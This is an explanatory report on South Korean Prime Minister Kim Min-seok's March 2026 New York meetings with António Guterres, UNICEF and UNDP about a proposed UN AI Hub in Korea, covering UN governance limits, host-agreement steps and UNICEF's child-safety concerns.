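# South Korean Prime Minister Kim Min-seok's March 2026 meetings in New York on a UN AI Hub

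## What was South Korea proposing, and why did its prime minister take it to New York?

In March 2026, South Korea was proposing a platform in Korea, tentatively named the UN AI Hub, where United Nations bodies would work with Korean ministries and companies on artificial intelligence (AI) tools for global problems. The Korean government had offered to host the platform but needed UN bodies to take part. On 16 March the prime minister, Kim Min-seok, went to New York to ask for their support. He met António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; Catherine Russell, the head of the children's fund UNICEF; and Alexander De Croo, the head of the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The next day, six UN bodies signed a letter of intent on the project in Geneva, and the project became known as the Global AI Hub.

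### Where the idea came from

Kim inherited the plan. The fullest account of its origins is Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026), which relies on officials and ruling-party staff who were assigning credit for a success they had just announced. They said the plan began in 2024, when Lee Jae-myung, now the president, led the Democratic Party and asked one of its lawmakers, Cha Ji-ho, for an AI strategy. Cha had worked with Doctors Without Borders and taught at the University of Manchester, and he knew senior people at the UN. He and Kim Woo-chang, a professor at the technical university KAIST, drafted a plan for an alliance of UN agencies.

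Koo Yoonchul, the deputy prime minister for the economy, presented a cruder version of the proposal in September 2025, when he told a symposium in Seoul that Korea had a good chance of attracting a "UN AI headquarters". His reasons, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Koo Yoonchul* (2025), were mostly industrial. He argued that combining American language models with Korean factories would benefit both countries. He also thought Korea could lead UN discussions on the dangers of robots and self-driving vehicles. He said little about what UN agencies would gain from moving any of their work to Korea.

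Korea then hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju in autumn 2025. The leaders' joint declaration provided for an Asia-Pacific AI Center in Korea, over the objections of some members. Kim Woo-chang, by then AI policy secretary in the president's office, suggested going much further and gathering the AI functions of all international organisations in Korea. The government formed a task force under the prime minister to pursue his idea.

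Officials also told Asia Business Daily that seven countries had competed for the hub (Korea, the United States, China, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India) and that the others had offered far more money. This is hard to reconcile with Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2026), an agency report from the day Kim left Seoul, which described the hub as a newly proposed Korean initiative. The account of the contest also does not name the body that ran it or give its rules or any of the sums. Other governments may well have offered UN agencies money to place AI work with them, but Korea was trying to create the hub it wanted to host rather than answering a call for bids.

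### What the hub was supposed to do

Officials described the hub in three different ways within nine days. On 10 March the prime minister's office described it as a new platform, headquartered in Korea, that would coordinate AI-related affairs across UN agencies, according to MLex's summary, *South Korea to initiate, host platform to coordinate AI issues* (2026). By 12 March, Lokmat Times was reporting that the hub would bring UN bodies together with Korea's public and private sectors to produce AI-based solutions to global issues. On 18 March, after the New York meetings, Kim told the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, that the hub was an international programme for advancing discussions on AI technology, rules and education, according to KPL's *PM discusses AI hub cooperation with Swiss president* (2026).

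These three functions have different requirements. Coordinating the AI work of UN agencies requires some authority over those agencies, and Korea has none. Building AI tools requires engineers, data and computing power. A programme of discussions needs little more than meeting rooms and a travel budget. The head of a UN body could sincerely welcome one of these without agreeing to the others, so praise for "the hub" in March 2026 may not have meant support for all three.

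Asia Business Daily reported that, under the plan, the UN would first build a joint AI platform with specialised staff, and each agency would then apply AI to its own projects. MLex reported that Korea also hoped to share AI infrastructure with the agencies and run joint projects with them.

Almost everything else was undecided. Breeze in Busan's *South Korea's UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026), published twelve days after the New York meetings, found no host city, no headquarters agreement and no public plan for what kind of institution might follow. It also found a more basic gap, which was that Korea had not explained what the hub would do that wasn't already being done elsewhere. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, already led the AI for Good programme from Geneva, which linked dozens of UN agencies, and the General Assembly had launched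 AI bodies of its own.

Korea did have a case as a host. Its AI law had been in force since January 2026, it had held an international AI summit in Seoul, and it already hosted the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries. Officials also told Asia Business Daily that others saw Korea as a country where they could share data safely without depending on the United States or China. Breeze in Busan considers arguments from neutrality weak because Korea is a treaty ally of the United States with a large stake in the American-led chip economy. It advised Korea to promise reliability and useful work instead. That seems right, and Kim's own trip illustrates the problem with claiming neutrality, since it began in Washington with talks about a Korean commitment to invest $350 billion in the United States.

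### The task force and the trip

In South Korea the president leads the government, and the prime minister, whom the president appoints with parliament's consent, coordinates the ministries. The hub needed such coordination because it involved diplomacy, science policy and the budget. On Tuesday 10 March Kim convened the first meeting of the task force, which drew on the whole government. According to MLex, the task force was to lead the creation of the platform, secure its headquarters for Korea and support Korea's part in UN discussions on setting it up. Cha and Kim Woo-chang were the task force's coordinators. In the same week Kim Min-seok became head of the committee bidding for the hub, so he travelled to New York as both the country's second-ranking official and the person in charge of the project.

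Such diplomacy was unusual for a South Korean prime minister. Bae (2026), in *Kim Min-seok's tenure ends as party leadership race looms*, remarks on how involved Kim was in foreign affairs and lists the bid among the achievements he could cite in a campaign to lead his party. That ambition gave him a reason to want visible results quickly, though it doesn't make the project less serious. Kim left office before the project was finished. Han Seong-sook took over as prime minister on 1 July 2026 (양, 2026, *韓총리 "AI 전환 속도감 있게…지역균형발전과 대·중소기업 동반성장 기대"*).

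Kim left Seoul on 12 March for a trip of about a week. He reached Washington the same day, local time, and met Vice President JD Vance at the White House, where the investment commitment was a main subject, according to Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Meets U.S. Vice President Vance* (2026). Kim told Korean journalists that he had an unscheduled 20-minute meeting with President Donald Trump on 13 March, and that much of it was about North Korea. Financial News' report on that briefing, *Prime Minister Kim* (2026), does not mention the hub.

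Kim went on to New York on 16 March, where he was scheduled to meet with the UN, UNICEF and UNDP. He then flew to Geneva, where he planned to see the heads of the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the International Organization for Migration (IOM). Cha, Kim Woo-chang and officials from several ministries accompanied him. His call with Swiss President Parmelin took place during the Geneva stay, at Parmelin's request. The prime minister asked Switzerland to take an interest in the hub, an awkward request if Switzerland was one of the rival bidders, as Korean officials later said it was.

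### Why Korea had to ask each body separately

The itinerary for this one proposal included six UN organisations because the Secretary-General runs only part of the UN system.

The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's central administration. It is funded largely by the UN's regular budget, $3.45 billion in 2026, to which member states pay fixed shares: 22% for the United States, 20% for China and 6.9% for Japan, according to *United Nations Issues*, a US Congressional Research Service briefing. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, approves that budget, so a Secretary-General who supported the hub could not use it to fund the hub without the Assembly's approval.

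UNICEF and UNDP are among the UN's funds and programmes. The General Assembly created each of these for a specific purpose, and each has its own leadership, budget and governing board. According to the UN's guide to its system, they rely on voluntary contributions, so they must persuade governments to fund them each year. Their leaders therefore have reason to listen to a donor such as South Korea, and to be polite to any government that brings them an idea. When one of them "welcomes" a proposal, it may be only a courtesy.

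The fifteen specialised agencies, which include the WHO, the ILO and the ITU, are more independent still. Each is a legally independent organisation with its own constitution, rules, members and budget (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The Secretary-General can coordinate with them but cannot give them orders. The IOM has a different status, as an organisation linked to the UN by agreement.

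Nobody in New York could award the hub to Korea. Guterres could endorse the idea and ask his own staff to work on it. Russell could bring in UNICEF and De Croo could bring in UNDP, within limits set by their boards, but neither could commit the other's agency. A platform for the whole UN system needed the agreement of each body that was to join, which is why Kim held separate meetings.

Korean officials believed the moment favoured them. They told Asia Business Daily that rivalry among UN organisations and a suspension of American funding had kept the UN from giving AI proper attention, and that the agencies had no AI experts. The UN was indeed short of money, and the United States owed its regular budget $1.31 billion at the end of September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The claim about experts is much too strong, given the ITU's work in Geneva. It would be fairer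 to say that many agencies had some AI work but few had money to expand it, so a government with funds and a plan could expect them to listen.

### From a friendly meeting to a working office

Several steps separate a good conversation from a staffed international office, and they commit the parties to very different things.

A meeting does not commit either side to anything. Each side usually publishes its own readout, an official summary that the other side has not signed, and the two may include different details. "Support" in a readout can mean support for a particular project, for a country's efforts in general, or just for the principle that countries should work together.

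In a letter of intent, the parties at least sign a shared statement that they mean to cooperate. Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies* (2026) describes the Geneva letter as a non-binding record of each agency's willingness to continue, with governance, structure and funding left to later talks. A signatory can withdraw without breaking any obligation. Breeze in Busan still regards such a letter as a real change, because once several UN bodies have signed, Korean ministries must start preparing for an institution that might be created. That is a fair point about Seoul, but the letter puts far less pressure on the agencies.

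A state's legal obligations to an international body it hosts begin with a host country agreement, a treaty-like contract between the two. Under the agreement, the state grants the body legal status, so that it can sign contracts, own property and employ people in its own name. The agreement also protects the body's premises and officials from the local courts to an agreed extent, and settles taxes, visas and the status of staff families. Without these terms, the body would depend on the goodwill of whichever government was in office.

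Korea already hosts the Green Climate Fund, which moved to Songdo, a district of the city of Incheon, under a formal headquarters agreement. Breeze in Busan recommends that agreement as a working template. But governments had founded the Fund in 2010 and its board chose Songdo in 2012, so there was already an institution to sign the agreement. The hub had no board, members or legal existence, so someone had to decide what it was before anyone could draft a host country agreement for it. A new UN programme would have to be created by the General Assembly, and a new independent organisation would need a founding treaty among states. Korea could avoid both by inviting existing agencies to open offices side by side, each under its own agreement. This would be the easiest course, but it would also yield the least of the system-wide coordination that the task force had set out to achieve.

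Funding is a separate commitment. The National Assembly must approve any money Korea promises, and it passes budgets one year at a time. A UN agency must either find the money in its own budget or accept a Korean contribution earmarked for the project. Breeze in Busan estimates that office space would be the smallest cost. Legal and language services, information security and the programmes themselves would cost more and continue for years. An agency would take a risk by sending staff to a hub whose funding depended on each year's budget debate.

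The mix of UN and Korean staff largely determines whether a hub is an international institution or a Korean institute with UN partners. Officials whom a UN agency posts to Korea answer to that agency, while Korean civil servants on loan have careers to return to in Seoul. In late May 2026, Korea was still negotiating with the UN over how many staff would come and what share would be Korean, Asia Business Daily reported.

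The steps don't have to happen in exactly this order, and Korea might settle for less than the full set. Breeze in Busan lists some smaller outcomes: a training platform, a centre for a single theme, a regional office, or functions spread over several sites. One agency could start such a project with Korean money and a few borrowed staff, long before the full hub legally existed.

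## What did Guterres support, and what could he promise?

Kim asked António Guterres to back the hub, and Guterres expressed support for Korea's multilateral AI efforts. This fell short of the help Kim wanted in bringing UN bodies to a platform in Korea. Supporting Korea's multilateral efforts does not imply a view on whether such a platform should exist, what it should do or where it should be. It is unclear whether Guterres went further on 16 March.

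### What he is reported to have thought of the hub

About ten weeks later, Asia Business Daily published a warmer account. People familiar with the negotiations told the paper that the Secretary-General, senior White House officials and the Swiss president had all called Korea's proposal innovative. Since the sources attributed the same word to all of them, it is probably a summary of a good reception, not a quotation.

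A March report in Diplomacy Beyond offers a partial check on what the officials said about Switzerland in May. It said President Parmelin told Kim he wanted to strengthen ties between the two countries and keep discussing the hub, which was polite but didn't commit Switzerland to anything. If the officials made Parmelin sound keener than he was, they may have done the same with Guterres. Even if Guterres did call the plan innovative, he wasn't promising to take part in it.

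Kim got more specific answers in Geneva the next day. According to the prime minister's office, as relayed by Diplomacy Beyond, the heads of the ILO, the IOM and the WHO supported the Korean initiative and agreed to stay in close contact about the details of the planned hub. This account is also one-sided, but it does concern the hub itself. All three organisations signed the letter of intent. The other signatories were the ITU, UNDP and the World Food Programme. The UN Secretariat, which Guterres runs, did not sign.

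The six bodies signed only a day after Kim saw Guterres, so they had probably settled most of the text before Kim reached New York. South Korea's foreign ministry had been arranging meetings with UN bodies, and the lawmaker Cha Ji-ho had been lobbying senior UN officials he knew, Asia Business Daily reported. The Secretary-General's support probably did little to bring these agencies in. Kim still had good reason to see him, because Guterres's disapproval might have made some of them hesitate.

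Korean accounts of meetings with Guterres also use the word "support" freely. After he met President Lee Jae-myung in September 2025, Lee's office reported that Guterres had called Seoul's approach to North Korea wise and promised the UN's support and assistance (대한민국 대통령실, *안토니우 구테레쉬 유엔 사무총장과 심도 있는 대화를 나눴습니다*, 2025). A year later it reported his "active support" for South Korea's diplomatic policy as a whole. He may well have said something similar each time, since a Secretary-General needs good relations with member states. But if he supports a country's whole foreign policy, his support for its AI efforts is weak evidence that he backs any particular project.

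Guterres had reasons not to endorse Korea as the host. The rival bidders that Korean officials later named included the United States and China, which can both veto Security Council decisions. The UN Charter bars the Secretary-General from taking instructions from any government, and publicly preferring one bidder would have annoyed the others. Even if there was no real contest, he would have been endorsing a host for an institution that nobody had yet defined.

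### What a Secretary-General can do

Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General is the UN's chief administrative officer and carries out tasks that the General Assembly, the Security Council and certain other UN organs give him. He has direct authority over his own staff. Otherwise, he relies mostly on his ability to bring people together and to be heard.

Guterres could have told the Secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to advise the Korean task force and work out how the hub would fit with the AI bodies the UN already had. He could also have accepted Korean money for a Secretariat project. The UN's financial rules allow a Secretary-General to take voluntary contributions whose purpose fits the UN's aims, though he needs further consent if accepting them would leave the organisation with extra costs. A small UN office in Korea, staffed by the Secretariat and paid for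 by Seoul, was probably the most he could have offered without a new decision by the member states.

His power to convene may have mattered more. The Secretary-General chairs the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination, where the heads of about thirty UN organisations meet, including those of the WHO, the ITU, UNICEF and UNDP. He could have put the hub on its agenda. The Korean task force wanted the hub to coordinate the agencies' AI work, and this board already existed to coordinate those agencies. To get that version of the hub, Korea had to persuade the board's members, and Guterres was the obvious person to raise it with them. He could not have decided it for them, because the board works by agreement and its members answer to their own governing bodies.

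Guterres's encouragement was also useful in itself. An agency head who wanted to join the hub could cite it to a doubtful board, and Kim could cite it when asking the National Assembly for money.

Guterres could not commit the agencies or spend money that member states had not approved. These limits also applied to his own proposal for a Global Fund for AI Capacity Development, which would help poorer countries use and govern AI. After submitting a report on ways to pay for such work, he announced in a September 2025 speech that he would soon consult member states and possible funders about the fund. The speech launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum. He could not create the fund by himself, nor could he promise Kim money for a Korean project.

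### Why Korea's offer suited him

Guterres had his own programme for AI, with three parts: science, policy and capacity. A Korean offer of money and technology fitted it well. He described the programme in the same September 2025 speech, a year after UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that covers AI.

The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI independently of governments. The General Assembly appointed its 40 experts on the Secretary-General's recommendation, after an open call for candidates from all regions and disciplines. Guterres wanted the panel to serve as an early-warning system. It has no power to regulate, but is meant to give all governments the same evidence, including those that cannot afford their own experts. Guterres addressed its first meeting shortly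 before Kim's visit and told the members that they had a huge responsibility to help shape how people use AI, according to the UN's political affairs department (UN DPPA, 2026).

For policy, the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting where governments discuss AI rules with companies, researchers and civil society. The panel's findings feed into it. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. In his speech, Guterres said its goals were to help make AI systems safe and trustworthy, to make countries' rules work together, and to encourage open-source tools and shared resources. Smaller groups of mostly rich countries, such as the G7 and the OECD, already discussed AI rules. He said the Dialogue would complement their work and that every country would now be able to take part.

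Capacity had the least formal backing, with only a report and a plan to consult people, while the panel and the Dialogue each had a General Assembly resolution. The report covered computing power, data, research, education, training and safety standards. Guterres said it suggested paying for these with philanthropic money, loans on easy terms, credits for computing time, fellowships and regional centres of excellence that several countries would share.

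South Korea, a rich country with a large chip industry, was offering to host a hub where UN bodies would build AI tools, and its government was willing to pay some of the cost. The proposal was close to a shared centre of excellence, so Guterres had reason to encourage it whatever he thought of the details.

Some versions of the hub, such as the programme of discussions Kim described to Parmelin, suited Guterres much less. He had presented the Dialogue as a stable home for coordinating AI governance. A second forum on rules, in Korea, would compete with it for the attention of governments, many of which have only a few officials who follow AI. A hub that built tools and trained people would fill a gap in his programme. His support for Korea's "multilateral AI efforts" left him free to welcome that kind of hub later and to resist a second forum on rules.

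### Did he support other countries in the same way?

Guterres also met Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi at the AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, less than a month before he saw Kim. According to the Indian government's account, he congratulated Modi on organising the summit with a view to "democratising AI and making it human-centric", and Modi praised his work on the scientific panel and his support for developing countries on AI (PMIndia (2026)). Like the Korean account, this is one side's version. In both, the host government reports praise for an AI project it wants to be known for, and the Secretary-General gets public backing for his own.

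The meeting with China is a harder test, because China was promoting a new international body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Guterres arrived in Shanghai on 16 July for the World AI Conference and a high-level meeting on AI governance. In an interview with China's state broadcaster that day, he said he hoped to ensure that AI would serve everyone, including the Global South, according to CRI's *구테흐스 유엔 사무총장, 인공지능은 모든 사람들을 위해 봉사해야* (2026). President Xi Jinping received him the next day (CRI's *시진핑 주석, 구테흐스 유엔 사무총장 회견* (2026)). CRI also reported Xi's prediction that the new organization would be an important milestone in the history of AI.

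It is unclear whether Guterres endorsed that organisation. He had been calling for AI that serves poorer countries since well before the trip, so one could read his remark about the Global South as support for the Chinese organisation, the Korean hub or his own proposed fund.

Guterres encouraged several governments that worked on AI and presented that work as a benefit to everyone, so his support for Korea looks like part of a general practice. He did have a reason to prefer the Korean plan to the Chinese one. The hub would consist largely of UN bodies, whereas the Chinese organisation would have its own members and could become a rival to the UN, which Guterres had called the main venue for the world's work on AI. But he could hardly have said so in public, because China is a permanent member of the Security Council and one of the UN's largest funders.

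Guterres took the same approach in November at an AI safety summit in the Caribbean, which the UN hosted with the government of Barbados. He said that countries differed greatly in their ability to deal with AI risks, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. He called for a multilateral framework to manage those risks, backed by independent oversight that people could trust. He added that there was no single way for countries to respond. They needed comparable tests of AI systems, a shared vocabulary, a way to learn from one another's serious accidents, and the ability to check that an AI system works safely in local conditions.

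Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people.

This list is more useful to Korea than the praise. For example, few small countries can afford a laboratory to test whether a medical chatbot gives safe advice in their own languages. UN agencies know which systems their partner countries are adopting, and Korea has the engineers and computing power to test them. Shared testing would also be a better response than another forum to the complaint that the hub would duplicate existing work.

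### From March to the end of his term

Korea had worked with Guterres on AI before anyone proposed the hub to him. It held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September 2025, when the Council met to discuss AI and international security. UN Photo's *Security Council Meets on Artificial intelligence and International Peace and Security* shows Guterres greeting President Lee, the Council's president that month, before the session. When the two met separately during that visit, Guterres praised Korea as a balanced voice at a time of international division and called it a trusted partner, according to 대한민국 대통령실, the South Korean presidential office.

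Lee and Guterres met again in New York on 22 September 2026, for the third time since Lee took office. 박 (2026) reported in *유엔 사무총장 만난 李 대통령 “‘싸울 필요 없는 평화가 가장 확실한 안보’* that Lee praised Guterres for ten years of defending multilateralism and international law. Most of what Lee's office released about the meeting concerned peace with North Korea. According to The Korea Herald's *Lee, UN chief Guterres discuss Korean Peninsula issues, S. Korea-UN cooperation* (2026), Guterres also praised Korea's work on international security, sustainable development and climate change, and said middle powers such as Korea mattered more than ever.

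The Korea Herald's report does not mention AI or the hub, which is some evidence that Guterres had nothing new to offer by then. Lee's office chose what to publicise, and it would probably have mentioned any new promise for the hub, one of the government's proudest projects. The omission doesn't mean Guterres had lost interest, since short press statements leave out a great deal and North Korea is always likely to come first.

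Korea gained a more definite role in October, though not from Guterres. On 16 October the president of the General Assembly appointed South Korea's UN ambassador, Cha Ji-hoon, as co-chair of the 2027 Global Dialogue, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). (Cha Ji-ho, the lawmaker who helped design the hub, is a different person.) The other co-chair is Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis. They will lead preparations for the meeting in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

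The appointment gives Korea some influence over how governments prepare to discuss AI rules at the UN, and regular contact with the diplomats who care most about the subject. It does not give Korea a hosting role. It may make the hub slightly harder to promote there, because other governments expect a co-chair to be impartial and would object if the ambassador used the Dialogue to advertise a Korean project. Korea's best use of the post is probably to learn what poorer countries want from AI cooperation and design the hub around that.

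Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN affairs. The General Assembly appoints each Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a candidate. Four candidates were due to take questions from member states and civil society groups in April 2026, according to 1 for 8 Billion's *SG Candidates to Face Questions before General Assembly on 21-22 April*. They were Michelle Bachelet, former president of Chile; Rafael Mariano Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency; Rebeca Grynspan, head of the UN's trade and development body; and Macky Sall, former president of Senegal.

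A General Assembly resolution established the panel and the Dialogue, so they will continue under the next Secretary-General. Guterres's supportive remark to Kim has no such basis, and his successor is free to ignore it. As of May, Korean officials aimed to launch the hub in 2027, Asia Business Daily reported, so they will need the new Secretary-General's cooperation for any work involving the Secretariat.

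## Why did UNICEF stress safety and ethics, and were its concerns met?

When Kim met Catherine Russell, UNICEF's executive director, on 16 March, she reportedly urged attention to safety and ethics. The reported remark is too brief to show what she wanted Korea to do, and it is unclear whether Kim's office or UNICEF summarized it. She was far more specific six weeks later, in a written interview before a visit to Seoul. By mid-May UNICEF had signed a letter of intent and reported that both sides wanted to build the hub in phases on firm legal foundations. It is much less clear what rules the hub will apply to data about children, or who could stop a project that broke them.

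### How AI can harm children

Russell named privacy violations, biased systems and misuse as risks in the interview, as Park reported in *UNICEF executive director visits Seoul to discuss AI hub partnership* (2026). There are real cases of each.

On privacy, 5Rights Foundation (2026), a charity that campaigns for children's rights online, cites work by Human Rights Watch on children's photographs. In 2024 Human Rights Watch found links to pictures of identifiable Brazilian and Australian children in LAION-5B, a huge data set that developers had used to train image generators. Some of the pictures came from family blogs with very few readers. The families had not agreed to this use, and deleting a link from the data set does not change models already trained on the picture.

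A Dutch scandal shows how a biased system can hurt children without handling any data about them. The tax authority used a risk-scoring system to choose which childcare benefit claims to check more closely, and the system counted not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Over several years, officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay large sums. The software was only part of the cause, but it directed officials' attention to families who already fell under suspicion easily.

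Misuse often involves tools not designed for children. In ten countries, a quarter of children feared that someone would turn their images into sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fakes), and a third worried about AI being used for scams or misinformation, according to UNICEF Canada (2026). These figures measure children's worries rather than actual abuse. But someone can make a deepfake of a child who has never used an image generator, so rules that cover only products for children would miss much of the danger.

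The hub was supposed to build tools for UN bodies, so Russell was probably more concerned about how those tools would handle children's data than about chatbots that befriend teenagers. Aid agencies hold records on sick, displaced and orphaned children, whose families often had little choice about handing over the information. A leak or a bad prediction could harm these children more than most others.

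### What a safeguard looks like in practice

Russell wanted child-rights safeguards "built in from the start, not added as an afterthought". In December 2025, UNICEF published the third edition of its guidance on how to do this. According to Digital Watch's *AI in practice across the UN system*, the guidance sets ten requirements based on the Convention on the Rights of the Child, including safety, data privacy and non-discrimination. It also calls for transparency, accountability and human oversight in any AI system that involves children.

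Some of the hub's partners had already accepted UNICEF's general approach. In January 2026, UNICEF and the ITU were among the bodies that signed a joint statement calling for AI that respects children's rights at every stage, from design to governance (CADE's *UN bodies issue joint statement on AI and children’s rights*). The ITU signed Korea's letter of intent in March.

Russell said one tool UNICEF was exploring was an early-warning system that could predict humanitarian crises before they fully developed. Suppose the hub built one that used clinic records, food prices and rainfall to predict surges in severe malnutrition.

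The engineers would first have to decide what data to collect. A model that makes predictions for whole districts needs the number of underweight children in each, but not their names. Clinics could therefore send weekly totals and keep the medical records themselves. Even totals can identify a child, though. If a small refugee settlement reports one severely malnourished two-year-old girl, her neighbours will know who she is. The usual remedy is to combine figures for small places with those for larger ones or to withhold very low numbers.

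That remedy makes the model less accurate for small communities, which may be the ones in most danger. So the privacy requirement conflicts with the requirement not to discriminate, and no technical setting fully satisfies both. Someone has to decide how to balance them, record the reasons and take responsibility for the result.

Next, the engineers would have to test the predictions. In a country with 200 districts, ten of which are heading for a crisis, a model that correctly flags eight of the ten and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 190 would raise 27 alarms, 19 of them false. That could still be very useful, since checking 27 districts is much easier than checking 200. But aid workers who know the area would need to check each alarm before moving food. They would also need the authority to send help to a district that the model had not flagged.

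The two missed districts matter just as much, because they could easily be places with few clinics, where hungry children never enter the records and so the data look reassuring. The engineers could truthfully report that the model catches 80% of crises even if it misses every district with a large nomadic population. To find this out before any agency relied on the model, they would have to test it separately on the groups most likely to be missing from the data.

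Finally, the hub would have to control who sees the results. A map of where hungry families are likely to move would help an aid agency, but it would also help an armed group trying to intercept them. A company that worked on the model might want to reuse the data in a commercial product. The lawmaker Cha Ji-ho told Asia Business Daily in May that designing global standards with UN agencies would create opportunities for Korean AI companies. A host government can reasonably want this, but it is also why UNICEF would want limits on data use written into the contracts before any company starts work.

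All of this is much easier to do early. If engineers trained the first version on medical records with patients' names, a later privacy rule would require them to retrain the model and track down every copy of the data.

### From the March meeting to a signature

Diplomacy Beyond lists the six bodies that signed the letter of intent in Geneva on 17 March, and UNICEF is not among them. UNDP signed even though Kim visited it on the same day he visited Russell, so the late date of his visit doesn't explain UNICEF's absence. UNICEF may have wanted firmer terms, or its lawyers may have needed more time.

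Russell spent 28 April in Seoul, where she met Kim, as well as the speaker of the National Assembly and a group of lawmakers who support UNICEF. In the interview published that day, she said the two sides were moving towards a letter of intent, which she called "a significant step". UNICEF's 18 May account of the visit described the letter as signed (Ji (2026), in *UNICEF Executive Director Visits Korea to Reaffirm Partnership for the World's Children*). It gave no signing date and quoted nothing from the letter. Russell had written her interview answers before she travelled, so the signing could have happened during her visit or in the three weeks after it. It is unclear whether the letter mentions safeguards for children.

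According to Ji, Kim and Russell both favoured a "phased approach" that would give the hub a sound legal basis and good governance. Ji's account does not list or date the phases. The phrase probably means that Korea and its partners would settle the hub's legal status and decide who runs it before it took on sensitive work.

This differs from the two stages in Korea's own plan, a joint platform and then each agency's projects. Both stages concern technology, and a government could complete them without settling who was responsible for the data. The two plans are compatible if the legal work comes first, but that work takes time, and Korean officials were proud of how fast they had moved. Asia Business Daily reported that a senior UN official told Cha's team that the UN had never, in the official's experience, united and signed an agreement so quickly. Such speed gives an agency worried about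 safeguards a reason to ask for phases.

### What Russell asked for and what she got

Russell told Park that the priority was for the hub to become "a credible multilateral platform", which she said required strong governance, sustainable financing and robust safeguards. She also wanted UNICEF to have a formal staff presence in the hub, and said the agency was working towards a host country agreement for that purpose.

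These were softer than typical conditions. In the same interview she said UNICEF was "very committed" to the initiative, and she did not say it would stay out if Korea fell short. UNICEF then signed while most of the points were still open. A letter of intent is easy to leave, so signing early was a defensible way to get a say in the design. But it also let Korea count UNICEF as a supporter before the hub had any rules, and on 21 May UNICEF joined eight other organisations in a public declaration on the project (Digital Today's *South Korea declares global AI hub vision with nine international organisations*).

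Kim met the concern about governance in principle by accepting that it should come early. For the malnutrition model, good governance would mean that a named person or board approves the project, hears complaints about it and can shut it down. If UN bodies only advised while a Korean ministry decided, UNICEF could object to a dangerous use of data but not prevent it. Breeze in Busan noted that the March letter left such matters open. The phased approach sets an order of work but does not establish who will have the final vote.

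Korea had only begun to arrange financing. In April the National Assembly approved 500 million won, a few hundred thousand dollars, for choosing a site. In late May officials were still discussing whether to include the hub's costs in the 2027 budget. Russell used the word "sustainable", and for a warning system, lasting funding is also a safety matter. If a health ministry has come to depend on the model and the money runs out, nobody will retrain it when conditions change, and it may go on producing confident predictions that are wrong. At their annual consultation in 2024, UNICEF and Korean representatives had already stressed the value of multi-year funding for humanitarian aid.

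UNICEF has had an office in Seoul since 2017, which manages relations with the government, the National Assembly and other organisations in Korea, according to UN in the Republic of Korea's *United Nations Children's Fund (UNICEF)*. Staff in the hub could instead review a design before anyone collected data for it, which is much more useful than reading a report afterwards. A host country agreement could guarantee that they answered to UNICEF and that the Korean authorities could not demand its files on children. But Russell had described the agreement only as a goal. The hub's location was also still undecided in late July, when the mayor of Incheon was asking international organisations to support his city's bid, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Incheon City Holds Meeting of International Organization Representatives* (2026).

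She put the most weight on safeguards, but they have the weakest documented answer. The mayor said the hub would establish global ethical norms for AI, but those are rules for others, and UNICEF was also concerned about the hub's own tools. A convincing answer would be a published rule that someone outside the project must test any tool involving children before it is used, along with a limit on what partners may do with the data. Korea's general promise of strong foundations doesn't commit it to such a rule.

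UNICEF continued to raise AI safety and ethics elsewhere. On 7 July it launched a coalition on children's rights and AI with France and Spain at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva (UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026)). During the General Assembly that autumn, it worked with partners on independent evaluation of AI systems, according to UNICEF's *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (2026). On 1 December Russell called for stronger government oversight of AI, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, *UNICEF chief urges tighter AI regulation to protect children* (2026). The evaluation work is the most relevant to Korea because it could supply outside testers for the hub's tools.

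### Does Korea's money weaken UNICEF's position?

Korea gives UNICEF $228.5 million a year from public and private sources combined, which made it the sixth-largest donor in the world in 2025, according to Park. In 2024 its contributions reached a record $142 million, more than double the year before (Ji (2025), in *Building Stronger UNICEF-Korea Alliance in Seoul*), though that figure seems to cover only government money.

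Park reported that the government had given more than $800 million since 2010. In its account of Russell's visit, UNICEF gives the same total but counts from 2020, probably by mistake. UNICEF says there that the money helped more than 112 million people, and elsewhere it describes reaching a similar number, over 110 million, from 2010 to 2025.

There are good reasons to think this money makes UNICEF less demanding. Other governments were cutting aid, and Russell used the same interview to ask Korea to expand one humanitarian programme and restore flexible funding for emergencies. An agency head who is asking a government for money will hesitate to criticise that government's favourite project in public. Korea has also spent more than two decades on UNICEF's Executive Board, so it helps supervise the agency that would set terms for the hub.

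Korea could not easily punish UNICEF for being difficult. It provides less than a twentieth of UNICEF's income, and a good part of that comes from the public through the Korean Committee for UNICEF, a fundraising body with over 450,000 monthly donors. In 2024 the committee was one of the three national committees that gave most to UNICEF's core resources, which UNICEF can spend where it sees the most need (UNICEF, 2025). The prime minister cannot withhold that money. The committee's donors give to protect children, so a scandal over children's data at a Korean hub would hurt both the committee and the government.

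UNICEF has also reported buying more than $900 million of goods, including vaccines, from Korean companies, which is more than the South Korean government had given it. One supplier, EuBiologics, has won UNICEF contracts worth over 100 billion won. Korean politicians therefore have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the agency.

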